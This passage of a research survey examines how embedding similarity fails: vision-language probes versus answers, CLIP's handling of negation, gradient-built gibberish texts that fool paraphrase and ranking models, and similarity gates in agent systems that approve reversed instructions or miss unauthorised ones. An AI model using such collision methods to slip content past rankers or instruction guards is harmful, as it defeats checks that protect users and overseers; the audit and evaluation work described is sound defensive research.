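Chandhok and colleagues compared probes with answers on recognition, counting and spatial relations. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) did the same for simple geometry, such as whether two circles overlap. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined the vectors the language model itself computes for an image. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied shapes that have no name. The table shows how often the correct answer could be read from the internal vectors and how often the model answered correctly.

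| Task | Source | From internal vectors | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues | 99.5% | 33.1% |
| Whether two circles overlap | Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues | 99.8% | 73.2% |
| Counting one to four objects | Chandhok and colleagues | 93.0% | 81.0% |
| Dog breeds | Chandhok and colleagues | 91.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | Chandhok and colleagues | 92.2% | 34.6% |
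| Matching art styles | Liu and colleagues | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Matching unnamed shapes | Shahgir and colleagues | 74.2% | 29.0% |

On line crossings, Phi-3.5, a small model with a CLIP encoder, did no better than guessing among three options. Yet its encoder's output contained almost all the information needed for the task, as did the output of the layer that adapts it for the language model. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found this using a probe trained on 4,410 images of exactly this kind, which gave it an advantage over Phi-3.5, which had only a written question to guide it. The result shows that a stage trained for the task can extract the answer, but not that a general-purpose model could easily do so.

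For dog breeds, the missing training is a likely cause. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concern breeds, so the language model had little chance to learn which visual features go with which names. A larger language model helped, raising LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 31.0% at 7 billion parameters to 49.4% at 34 billion, while the accuracy of probes on its encoder stayed at about 90%.

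Shahgir and colleagues compared models' internal vectors directly, without training a probe. They showed each model a reference shape in one image and four candidates in another, then checked which candidate's vectors were most similar to the reference's. For randomly generated squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B's vectors matched the reference to the right candidate 74.2% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 29.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers used vectors from whichever layer worked best, which raises the first figure a little, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

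With familiar shapes such as stars and circles, the same model reached 97.3% after reasoning in words. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that these models tend to name what they see and compare the names, which fails when a shape has no name. They tested this by teaching Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, through tasks that didn't involve comparing two images. Its accuracy rose to 86.0% with ordinary nouns such as "cup" and to 62.8% with random strings.

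The model did not need names to match shapes. Training it on 1,000 pairs of images from the matching task raised its accuracy on new squiggles of similar complexity to 98.7%. It also scored 99.4% on small mazes, which it had never trained on, so it had learned to compare shapes and not just to recognise particular ones. Many of the details that differ between the images in CLIP-blind pairs, such as camera angle or the shape of a part, are also hard to name, so a similar reliance on names might explain some of those failures.

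**The encoder sometimes does lose information.** Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP encoder with the version inside LLaVA-OneVision, which had been trained further with the language model. The original did better on all six tests, which included outlining an object and finding the same point in two images. The language model's processing made up the difference on only three. So training an encoder together with a language model can remove visual information even while the combined system improves at answering questions.

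The same paper also reports clear cases where the model failed to use information in its internal vectors. On 33.3% of the questions about which of two pictures shares a third picture's style, the internal vectors pointed to the right picture but the model gave the wrong answer. The reverse happened on only 6.0% of the questions. Liu and colleagues also improved the internal vectors by placing relevant text before the image. Telling the model that a scene showed a highway at night raised its score for labelling regions of the picture from 63.4 to 68.2, while false descriptions lowered it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a question changes what an image embedding captures.

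**A weak probe can miss spatial information that the encoder provides.** Chandhok and colleagues found that probes on the encoder were poor at distinguishing above, below, left and right, and concluded that *Eyes Wide Shut?* was right to blame the encoder for spatial failures. But the models answered correctly more often than the probes did. Unless the models were guessing from the wording of the question, the information must have come from the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues had averaged each image's patch vectors before training the probes, which probably removed much of the information about where things were. LLaVA-1.5 receives the patches separately and in order, so it could use that information on What'sUp.

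### Negation is present in CLIP's text embeddings

Negation was MultiMon's clearest category of failure on captions, and every new pair scored above the similarity cut-off. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP's text embedding records the word "no" but the matching score gives it too little weight, so these failures don't show that the text encoder ignores the word.

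When COCO photographs were ranked by their CLIP similarity to prompts such as "a dog" and "no dog", the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Each ranking was scored by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every incorrect image above every correct one gives 0. CLIP scored 0.88 at finding images that contain an object but only 0.11 at finding images without it, which means that for a prompt like "no dog" it usually ranked photographs with dogs above those without.

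To see why, they split the embedding $t$ of "no dog" into a part parallel to $t_X$, the embedding of "a dog", and a remainder $t_\perp$ at right angles to it. For an image embedding $v$, the score becomes

$$v\cdot t=(t\cdot t_X)(v\cdot t_X)+v\cdot t_\perp.$$

The first term is larger when the image contains a dog, even though the prompt is "no dog". Since "no dog" and "a dog" have similar embeddings, $t\cdot t_X$ is large and this term dominates the ranking. Any opposing effect of "no" must come from the second term.

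Ranking images by the second term alone gave an AUROC of 0.68, which is noisy but better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Increasing that term's weight in the full score raised the AUROC from about 0.12 to 0.66 without changing the encoder. Alshehri and colleagues reached 0.89 with a simpler method, using CLIP to estimate the probability $p$ that a dog is present and then ranking the images by $1-p$. This method takes the negation from the wording of the query instead of from the embedding, so it shows how well CLIP detects the object, not how well it encodes "no".

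Phrases like "neither a dog nor a cat" are a harder case. The remainder alone gave an AUROC of 0.17, which means it usually scored images containing the objects higher than images without them, and increasing its weight didn't help. CLIP's embedding responds consistently to the phrase, but not in a way that helps find images containing neither object. A search that only checks whether captions have similar embeddings would miss this difference between the two kinds of prompt.

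### Does image-to-image similarity mean anything?

Some researchers consider the similarity between two CLIP image embeddings unreliable because CLIP's training never compares images with each other. If they are right, the search for CLIP-blind pairs is unsound, because it starts from this similarity. They point out that two images can be equally close to the text "cat" whether they are near each other or far apart. They also found that a photograph of a cat can be closer to a photograph of a dog than to another photograph of a cat, and that retrieval improves when one image is replaced with a text that stands for it.

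Herzog and Wang dispute each of these points. As with captions, an image's similarities to enough different texts determine its embedding, so image-to-image similarities follow from the image-to-text similarities CLIP learned.

Herzog and Wang also repeated the cats-and-dogs test with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Retrieving pictures of the same animal by image similarity scored 87.1 with CLIP and 81.8 with DINOv2, on a scale where 100 is perfect. If CLIP's text-based training were the problem, DINOv2 should have done better. They suggest instead that the task is ambiguous, since a photo of a cat on a sofa has a lot in common with a photo of a dog on the same sofa, and the encoder has no information that only the animal matters.

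To test this, they kept only the directions in the embedding space along which the names of ordinary objects differ most, then compared images again. Average retrieval across 13 datasets rose from 53.7 to 61.3 for the larger of two CLIP models, more than replacing an image with text achieved. The same step made results worse for finding scenes with the same weather or time of day. Ordinary cosine similarity therefore reflects real features of the images but mixes them all together, and the best way to compare two images depends on the task.

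Herzog and Wang caution that their experiments show only that the usual evidence for misalignment doesn't establish it, not that misalignment never occurs. They tested only retrieval and classification, not questions about small details. Their results make it reasonable to treat a CLIP similarity of 0.95 as a sign that two images share most of what CLIP represents strongly, but not to conclude that CLIP has lost any particular difference between them.

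Vision-only encoders have the same limitation, which matters because DINOv2 serves as the reference encoder. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested whether encoders could be used to find the one view out of four that contradicts the others, for example because two objects have swapped places. For each of 17 encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2 models, the test selected the view with the lowest average similarity to the other three. This view was the correct one 16.9% to 21.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and only 5.0% to 9.9% of the time when objects had swapped places. People scored about 97%. The contradictory view often isn't the one that looks most different overall. A search that uses DINOv2 to decide whether two images differ will probably discard many pairs that differ only in arrangement, including pairs like those in What'sUp.

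### What remains of the propagation claim

*Eyes Wide Shut?* argued that CLIP's weaknesses propagate to the models built on it. This is clearly true of systems that output a ranking by CLIP similarity. If two images have nearly the same embedding, an image search can separate them only by a small margin, and CLIP's score of 1.9% on What'sUp shows how poor the results can be. The user of such a search gets the same ranking whether or not the patches contained the answer.

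For a model that receives the patches, a high similarity between [CLS] vectors is only a reason to test the pair, though it can be a good one. Zhao and colleagues used similar pairs as a quick way to write questions that models were likely to get wrong, and that use doesn't depend on why the models fail. But LLaVA-1.5 got most of the left/right pairs right despite their extreme similarity, so the search will also return pairs that the larger system handles well.

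The experiments with DINOv2 are still evidence that the choice of encoder affects the result. But an encoder can help by making a detail easier to use, even if CLIP's patches already contained it. To attribute a particular failure to CLIP, we would have to show that even a well-trained probe can't recover the detail from all 576 patch vectors. If the probe can recover it, better training for the language model is the more likely remedy, as it was for the squiggles.

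## Colliding inputs built by optimisation or by controlled edits

Mining can only find pairs of inputs that are already in the collection. To find other pairs, an algorithm can start from one input and construct another that the model treats as equivalent, or a researcher can change a sentence's meaning by a fixed rule and measure how far the embedding moves.

### Constructing a text that collides with another

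Song and colleagues start from a text $x$, such as a search query, and look for a text $c$ that solves

$$\max_{c}\;S(x,c)\quad\text{with } c \text{ unrelated to } x,$$

where $S$ is the similarity score of the model under test. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are over $10^{89}$ possible texts of 20 words, so no program can try them all. Gradients show how to raise a score without trying everything, but they need quantities that vary continuously, and a text is a sequence of separate words.

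The solution is to allow mixtures of words for a while. At each position $t$, the algorithm keeps a number for every word in the vocabulary, collected in a vector $z_t$, and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\check c_t=\mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau).$$

The model then receives the average of all the word vectors, weighted by these probabilities. A position might be 60% "river" and 40% "prince". The similarity score now changes smoothly with $z_t$, so gradient ascent can raise it. A lower temperature $\tau$ pushes each mixture closer to a single word. Because the mixtures are not real text, the algorithm then works from left to right, tries the most promising real words at each position and keeps those that score best when combined with the mixtures at later positions. It repeats both stages, starting from the text it has found, until the score stops rising. This method requires full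 access to the model's weights.

To keep $c$ unrelated to $x$, Song and colleagues removed the content words of $x$ from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 words the model scored as most similar to $x$. They checked the results with BERTScore, a separate similarity measure that serves the same purpose as a reference encoder. On one paraphrase dataset, real paraphrases averaged 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the constructed texts averaged −0.22.

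For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer or its sellers are hoaxing people, the algorithm produced "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince". The model classified this as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. The text is gibberish, but the word filter allowed "Seller" and "marijuana", so the shared topic may have contributed to the score.

The table gives the results on four tasks, with two datasets for the first. The last column is for a simpler search that replaces one word at a time.

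| Task | What counts as success | Constructed text | Simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases (Microsoft corpus) | score above 0.5 | 97.8% | 67.3% |
| Detecting paraphrases (Quora questions) | score above 0.5 | 97.3% | 54.8% |
| Ranking documents for a query | irrelevant article reaches the top 10 | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | constructed reply ranks first | 99.8% | 78.5% |
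| Choosing sentences for a summary | constructed sentence ranks first | 99.4% | 67.9% |

For document ranking, Song and colleagues inserted the constructed sentence into irrelevant articles that the system had ranked between 900th and 1,000th. The articles' median rank rose from about 1,000 to about 10. The system combines a keyword score with a neural score, but the inserted sentences contained no words from the query, so the whole rise came from the neural score.

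Most of these results concern complete models, not encoders that embed each text separately. The paraphrase and document models read both texts together, and the summary model processes all the sentences of an article jointly. Only the dialogue task included a model that encodes the two texts separately, but a high score from that model doesn't require nearly equal embeddings. The score is a dot product, so a longer vector can raise it without pointing in the same direction as the other vector. The constructed replies averaged 23.8 on this score, and the real replies averaged 17.1.

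The collisions are also specific to the model they were built for. When Song and colleagues tried texts built for one BERT model on another that had started from the same pretrained weights, 64.5% still worked. None worked on RoBERTa, a similar model with separate pretraining. Such a collision is therefore better evidence about one set of weights than about a distinction that encoders in general lose. By contrast, MultiMon found failures on negation and semantic roles in both CLIP and T5. Inputs still collide in newer encoders. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2026) found that nonsense inputs often retrieve the same top result as a meaningful query.

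### Images with different content and the same output

Earlier work on images had produced such collisions. The classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues ran backwards gave identical outputs for pictures of different things, although it was about as accurate as ordinary classifiers. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18. The same failure appeared in a conventional network, ResNet-152, when they adjusted the pixels of one image until the network's outputs approximately matched those for another, so the first classifier's special design wasn't responsible.

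A toy task suggests that more training data wouldn't necessarily help. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction.

The networks that could run backwards kept the difference between the two inputs, but the classifier left it unread, in the sense used above for LLaVA-1.5. The two final vectors matched only in the part that determines the class. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the part that the first one ignored, it didn't fail on the points they had moved between the spheres.

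The later study by Jacobsen built collisions without using the model. For each handwritten digit, the program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then changed the original to look more like it. When the program changed only a few pixels, 55% of the edited images looked like a different digit to most of the people who judged them. The figure was 21% when it could change every pixel slightly.

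An ordinary classifier agreed with people on 54% of the successful few-pixel edits, while one designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed on 38%. The gap is about nine images, so its exact size is uncertain. The ordinary classifier kept the old label on every successful edit of the other kind.

### Measuring how far a negation moves an embedding

With text, it is much easier to change the meaning on purpose, such as by deleting "no" from "rain with no thunder". But a cosine similarity of, for example, 0.9 between the two versions is hard to interpret on its own, because many encoders give high similarities to almost any pair of texts.

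Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, solved this problem by comparing each edit with two reference points. They tested CLAP, which does for sound recordings what CLIP does for images, and WAVE-7B, a newer model based on a language model. They wrote 1,000 queries that each asked for two sounds "with no" third sound. If $q$ is the embedding of such a query, $a$ that of the version asking for the third sound, $p$ that of a paraphrase and $r$ that of an unrelated query, they calculated

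$$\text{affinity}=\frac{\cos(q,a)-\cos(q,r)}{\cos(q,p)-\cos(q,r)}.$$

A value of 0 means that the opposite query is as far away as an unrelated one, and 1 means that it is as close as a paraphrase. The average was 1.07 for five versions of CLAP and 1.05 for WAVE-7B, so the opposite query was slightly closer than the paraphrase. In CLAP, the negation moved the embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the two wanted sounds did, and in WAVE-7B only 12% as far, with distance measured as one minus the cosine similarity.

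Part of this comes from the wording. The opposite query differs from the original by one word, while the paraphrase replaces "no" with "without" and swaps the order of the two sounds, so the opposite query is closer to the original in wording. The results show that a small change of wording can reverse the request and barely move the embedding, but the values slightly above 1 don't prove that the encoders represent the opposite as closer in meaning.

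Kuan and Lee then tested the consequences with pairs of recordings that had the same background sounds. One recording contained the forbidden sound, and the other contained a different sound of the same general type and loudness. CLAP's similarity to the negated query was on average 0.018 higher for the recording with the forbidden sound, compared with 0.072 higher for the query that asked for this sound. Adding "no" therefore reduced the difference by three-quarters but did not reverse it. In WAVE-7B, it reduced the difference by only about a quarter, from 0.022 to 0.016. This resembles Alshehri and colleagues' finding that "no" changes CLIP's embedding of "no dog", but too little to change the ranking.

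The models did worst on multiple-choice questions about real recordings where the correct description said that a particular sound was absent. On one dataset, the eight models answered between 0.2% and 1.1% of these questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. A model that only matches the sounds named in a description would do this badly. For a recording of a barking dog, it would choose "no dog is barking" over "nobody is speaking" because the first mentions a dog.

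The harm was smaller in ordinary searches. When Kuan and Lee added a mention of an absent sound to full captions from the same dataset, the share of searches in which the right recording came first fell from 34.1% to 26.1%. The rest of the caption still described the recording well enough for many searches to succeed.

### Problems in scoring edits to whole documents

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, edited long documents (US bills, news articles and biomedical papers). Some edits damage the text without changing its meaning, for example by deleting every tenth character or replacing letters with digits. Others are meant to change the meaning. A good similarity measure should rate the damaged document closest to the original, then a summary, then the altered document. The best of five embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-001, scored 0.319 out of 1, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small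 scored 0.011. The Levenshtein ratio, which compares texts character by character and ignores meaning, scored 0.333.

It isn't clear what these low scores measure. The main text defines the score as the share of documents for which the whole ranking is right, while the appendix averages how often each of the three comparisons within the ranking is right. The results fit the appendix better. The Jaccard index ignores word order, so it rates a document with its words shuffled as identical to the original and can never rank it last, as a correct ranking requires. It would therefore score 0 under the main text's definition, but it scored 0.163. Under the appendix's definition, a measure that always gets one comparison right and the other two wrong scores 0.333. The best performers probably did this, since many of their scores on individual collections lie between 0.31 and 0.34.

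The benchmark is also weak evidence about whether embedding models notice a negation or a changed number. The main text gives negation and altered facts as examples of changes in meaning, but the appendix names only two of the three edits, shuffling the sentences and shuffling the words. A bill with its sentences in random order still contains every provision, and someone searching for the bill might reasonably consider the shuffled version closer to the original than a summary.

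Another test in *SAGE* favours word counting by design. Goel and colleagues inserted meaningless filler text equal to a proportion $p$ of the document's length and expected the similarity to fall to

$$1-\frac{p}{1+p}=\frac{1}{1+p}.$$

If a document has $n$ distinct words and the filler adds $pn$ new ones, the Jaccard index is $n/(n+pn)$, which is the same formula. Jaccard's overall lead on this part of the benchmark, 0.905 to 0.794 for the best embedding models, comes almost entirely from these insertions. When the edit removed text, Jaccard averaged 0.85 and Cohere's embed-v4.0 0.87.

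### Choosing which edits to test

Even when a test covers only negation, its designer has to decide which kinds to include. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) draws on logic and linguistics to classify them. The table shows the main types, with examples adapted from the paper's.

| Type | Typical markers | Query | Text with the opposite sense |
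|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential | no, not, none | films that do not feature Tom Hanks | a film that features him |
| Exception | besides, except | Tom Hanks films besides *Forrest Gump* | an article about *Forrest Gump* |
| Quantifiers | all, some, with a negation | all films with Tom Hanks | a claim that there are none |
| Affixal | un-, in-, -less | films with unhappy endings | films with happy endings |
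| Implicit | refuse, deny, fail | films that failed people's expectations | a film that succeeded |
| Antonyms | fast and slow | a film in which he runs very fast | a film in which he runs slowly |

GPT-4o-mini generated two datasets, with 1,505 and 1,479 items. Each item has two queries, such as which wavelengths chlorophyll absorbs and which it doesn't, and a matching passage for each. The score is pair accuracy, the share of items where the model ranks the right passage first for both queries, so guessing would give 25%.

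Most models that encode the query and passage separately did poorly on every type of negation, with Sentence-T5 as the main exception. Most cross-encoders, which process the query and passage together, did well. A cross-encoder can compare "not" in the query with the passage's content, while a separate encoder has to represent the word in a vector without access to the passage. Processing both texts together evidently helps with ordinary negation but doesn't prevent constructed collisions. The models that Song and colleagues fooled with gibberish on paraphrases and document ranking also used this design.

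Exceptions gave significantly different results from the other types, and there is also a logical reason to treat them separately. An article about Tom Hanks films other than *Forrest Gump* is a correct result for both "Tom Hanks films" and "Tom Hanks films besides *Forrest Gump*", so returning it for both is not a mistake, even if the test expects a different ranking.

The generated items also contain ordinary errors. The paper's example passage about chlorophyll says that most plants have "no green color". Annotators who checked 5% of the items chose the intended passage as the relevant one only 71–77% of the time. Pairs made with a rule or prompt that is supposed to change the meaning therefore need human checking, just as mined pairs do.

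Petcu and colleagues also classified the contents of two earlier tests of negation in search. In ExcluIR, 2,820 of 3,452 items, or about 82%, concerned exclusion. In a set of 225 pairs from NevIR, three types of negation accounted for 177, and another 31 contained no negation that the classifier recognised. The classifier is a language model with an accuracy of about 87%, but errors of that size wouldn't explain such uneven coverage. A model could do well on either test and still fail on kinds of negation that the test hardly covers.

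Some kinds of meaning are difficult to change by rule. For example, "Sam quit smoking" and "Sam didn't quit smoking" both presuppose that Sam used to smoke. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "Bart managed to pass the test" implies that his success was unexpected, although the sentence doesn't say so. They found that leading embedding models did only slightly better than a baseline that counts which words occur on seven datasets about implied meaning, speakers' attitudes and social meaning. A test made by inserting "not" or changing a number would miss these weaknesses.

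### Optimisation, edits and mining compared

Optimisation is the best way to show that a collision exists, because it isn't limited to sentences that someone has written or thought of. It can also start from any input. But a search that may use any sequence of words will often produce one that no user would enter, and such a collision is little evidence of how often the system fails in normal use. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that the model has no collisions. On document ranking, for example, the simpler search got none of the irrelevant articles into the top ten, while the better one got half of them there.

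Edits are more useful for measuring a known weakness. The researcher knows what changed in each pair, can test many models on the same items, and can produce as many examples as needed, including ones that are rare in existing collections, such as negation in image captions. But an edit test covers only the categories its builders thought of, as the gaps in ExcluIR and NevIR show.

Mining is better at suggesting categories because it can find natural pairs that differ in ways nobody chose in advance. However, the pairs it finds depend on the collection and the reference encoder.

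MultiMon already combines mining with edits, since GPT-4 writes new pairs for each category found by mining. Kuan and Lee's scale would measure these pairs better than a fixed similarity cut-off. For each new pair about "few" and "many" books, one would also embed a paraphrase and an unrelated caption, and check whether changing the quantity moves the embedding further than a harmless rewording does.

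## Similarity checks in agent systems that approve reversed instructions

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, and the software around them contains many automatic checks. One kind, the similarity gate, embeds two texts, computes their cosine similarity and approves or rejects according to a fixed threshold. Because the gate uses only this score, it treats two texts with opposite meanings as equivalent if they score above the threshold.

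In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited gates that do four different jobs. LlamaIndex and LangChain are software libraries for building applications on language models.

| Job | Example | Cosine threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting changed instructions | a drift guard in a production system | 0.60 | the guard accepts the rewrite as the same instruction |
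| Grading answers | LlamaIndex's similarity evaluator | 0.80 | the answer counts as correct |
| Reusing cached answers | caches in the style of GPTCache | 0.80 | the user gets the stored answer to an earlier question |
| Removing duplicates | LangChain's redundancy filter | 0.95 | the filter drops one of the two documents |

A keyword search returned 36 other possible gates. Frias read the code of 11 and found that nine were real gates, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. This shows that the pattern occurs in practice, but not how common it is.

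Agents' memories use similar gates. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory that rejects new facts too similar to existing ones. The memory in *Entity-Collision* (2026) blocks new entries at a similarity of 0.92. When two stored entries score above 0.95, it suppresses one without calling a language model. If a user reverses an earlier instruction, a gate like this could discard the correction as a duplicate.

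### A guard that approved all 56 changes

The drift guard is meant to catch rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. It computes drift as one minus the cosine similarity and raises an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4. Frias tested it on 15 faithful rewrites and 56 edits that changed the meaning, such as replacing "must" with "should", altering a quantity or deleting a condition. The guard raised no alarm on any of the 71 texts. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, yet the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

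The threshold was clearly badly set. The altered instructions all scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993, so a guard that only reacts below 0.60 could never react to any of them. But a better threshold would hardly have helped. Frias measured this with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching altered texts and to accepting faithful ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{altered texts caught}}{\text{all altered texts}}+\frac{\text{faithful texts accepted}}{\text{all faithful texts}}\right)$$

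A guard that approves everything scores 0.5. The best possible threshold, chosen using the test answers, scored 0.573 on the first set of texts and 0.550 on the second. The first set had 26 altered and five faithful texts, so a score of 0.573 is possible only if the guard caught nine of the 26 alterations and wrongly flagged one of the five faithful rewrites.

The main problem is therefore the similarity measure. On the second set, it separated faithful from altered texts with an AUROC of 0.267, so in about 73% of comparisons the altered text was closer to its original than the faithful text was. No threshold can correct a ranking that is mostly backwards. Reversing the guard to flag texts that are too similar would raise its score on this set, but it would then rank exact copies as the most likely to be altered.

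The guard did worse on two other kinds of change than on negation. Its AUROC for negation was 0.433 on the first set and 0.442 on the second, compared with 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities and 0.000 and 0.125 for weakening "must" to "should". Each type had only a few examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a test that only inserted "not" would have missed the changes the guard handled worst.

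### Why reversals score higher than restatements

Changing one word reverses the instruction "Always delete the backup after the audit" to "Never delete the backup after the audit". The two sentences share five of seven distinct words, so their Jaccard index is 5/7, or about 0.71. A faithful restatement, "Once the auditors finish, remove every saved copy", shares only the word "the" with the original, so the index is 1/13, or about 0.08. In Frias's texts, the index averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

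Reversing an instruction usually takes a small edit, while restating it in fresh words replaces most of the sentence. Lexical overlap is therefore a confounder, because it varies with meaning and can produce the result on its own. If cosine similarity mainly follows wording, a reversal will look like agreement and a restatement like a change.

Frias tested how strongly this affects an evaluation, using nine encoder configurations and two tasks. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses are distinct and whether a constraint survives a rewrite. For each task, Frias compared ten closely worded reversals with ten restatements in different words. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.040 in the rest. An evaluator who saw only these results might conclude that encoders represent opposites as more alike than paraphrases.

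That conclusion wouldn't follow, because an encoder might register the reversal quite well and still score 0 if the difference in wording affects its embeddings more. Counting shared words would also score close to 0 on these pairs, since the reversals share far more words with the original than the restatements do.

A guard that measures word overlap directly can produce both false negatives and false positives. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested one such guard on messages passed between agents. It missed 8 of 19 outputs that passed on an unauthorised instruction and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies.

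### Holding the wording fixed

To separate the two effects, Frias built matched pairs. Each original instruction has four variants, which combine the same or the opposite meaning with close or distant wording. The variants for the backup example could look like this, with the Jaccard index in brackets.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Always erase the backup after the audit (0.71) | Once the auditors finish, remove every saved copy (0.08) |
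| Opposite meaning | Never delete the backup after the audit (0.71) | Once the auditors finish, keep every saved copy (0.08) |

Comparing "never delete" with "remove every saved copy" is misleading because the two differ in both meaning and wording. The matched design compares texts only within a column, where word overlap is the same, so any difference in similarity must come from something other than overlap. Frias's set has 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of the two tasks. The matching used only word counts, so no encoder influenced which pairs were included.

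Comparisons within a row measure how well cosine similarity tracks wording when the meaning stays the same. The AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 for every configuration, partly because the close and distant versions differed so much in overlap. When the differences in overlap were smaller, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The AUROC for meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across the nine configurations and two tasks. The configuration in the production guard scored 0.535 and 0.440, about the same as guessing. The two best encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90 when separating complete reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap.

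These encoders do detect many reversals, although the figures probably overstate how well. Each figure is based on ten reversals and ten paraphrases, and the best two of nine will usually be ahead partly by luck. The highest score, 0.900, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. Eight of the 18 combinations were clearly better than guessing.

Matching on overlap also overturned one of Frias's findings. In the unmatched comparison, reversing an instruction moved the embedding less than restating it did in all 180 cases, and Frias briefly treated this as a main result. With overlap held fixed, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

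Comparing natural negations with natural paraphrases can't show that an encoder is blind to negation. The same caution applies to Kuan and Lee's audio results and to comparisons between MultiMon's categories. Rule-based edit tests need to pair each harmful edit with a harmless one of the same size.

The matched results don't show that the gates work, though, because a gate has to handle close reversals and distant restatements together, as in the unmatched comparison. The best threshold for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, with a median of 0.264. Frias also tested five thresholds from existing software and published advice with every configuration and both tasks. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700 in these 90 combinations, and the median was 0.525.

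With default settings, LlamaIndex's evaluator accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain's filter dropped the conflicting document in 20% to 90% of cases. Developers were unlikely to notice, because none of the four test suites Frias examined contained two texts with similar wording and opposite meanings.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tried three repairs on the guard's two sets of instructions. The first set came from the project, and a separate language model session wrote the second without seeing the first or the code. For all the scores below, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

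| Repair | Project's own texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder with one of the two best | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Use cosine similarity and word overlap together | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model trained to detect contradictions | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The better encoder failed because the guard's texts aren't matched for wording. Combining cosine similarity with the Jaccard index looked more promising, and Frias had predicted that it would work. In the project's own texts, faithful rewrites had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 and altered ones about 0.65, so high overlap was a useful sign of alteration. In the new texts, the index for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so high overlap was no longer a useful sign, but a team that had tested the repair only on its own examples would have adopted it without discovering this.

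The third repair used a natural language inference model, which reads both texts together and judges whether one implies or contradicts the other. Its score on the new texts has a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71, so it could be useless or moderately useful. This uncertainty matters for designs such as *MELD* (2026), which merges two memories only if they are similar, don't contradict each other and apply in the same context. *MELD* keeps a rule about storing customer data in the EU separate from a similar US rule, even though their similarity score is 0.93. But its protection against reversed instructions is only as good as its contradiction check. Encoders trained to detect negation are another option, but they would also need testing on texts from a different source.

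The audit is small and has one author. One person labelled the pairs, and each cell of the matched design contains ten pairs per task. A single language model generated the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end and tested the library components on these same texts, not in working products. The audit gives strong evidence that this particular guard can't do its job, since it approved everything, but much weaker evidence about how often other gates fail in the same way.

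### Wrong answers from semantic caches

Similarity checks have been measured on a larger scale in semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. This avoids running the model again. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", which should share an answer. They found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily.

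Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, explain why this overlap defeats any threshold. They call a match valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question. Suppose the cache holds an answer to question $k$, the new question $q^+$ could validly reuse it, and another new question $q^-$ could not. If

$$\cos(k,q^-)\ge\cos(k,q^+),$$

then every threshold that lets $q^+$ through also lets $q^-$ through.

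On ordinary questions, with a similarity threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of matches were valid for chat prompts, 14.2% for web searches and 53.3% for classification prompts. These figures are low partly because the encoder, E5, tends to give high similarities even to unrelated questions.

Thresholds don't carry over between encoders either. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that with the MiniLM encoder, 0.55 is the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour. With gte-base, 0.55 is below the average similarity between two random questions, so almost any pair would pass a threshold of 0.55.

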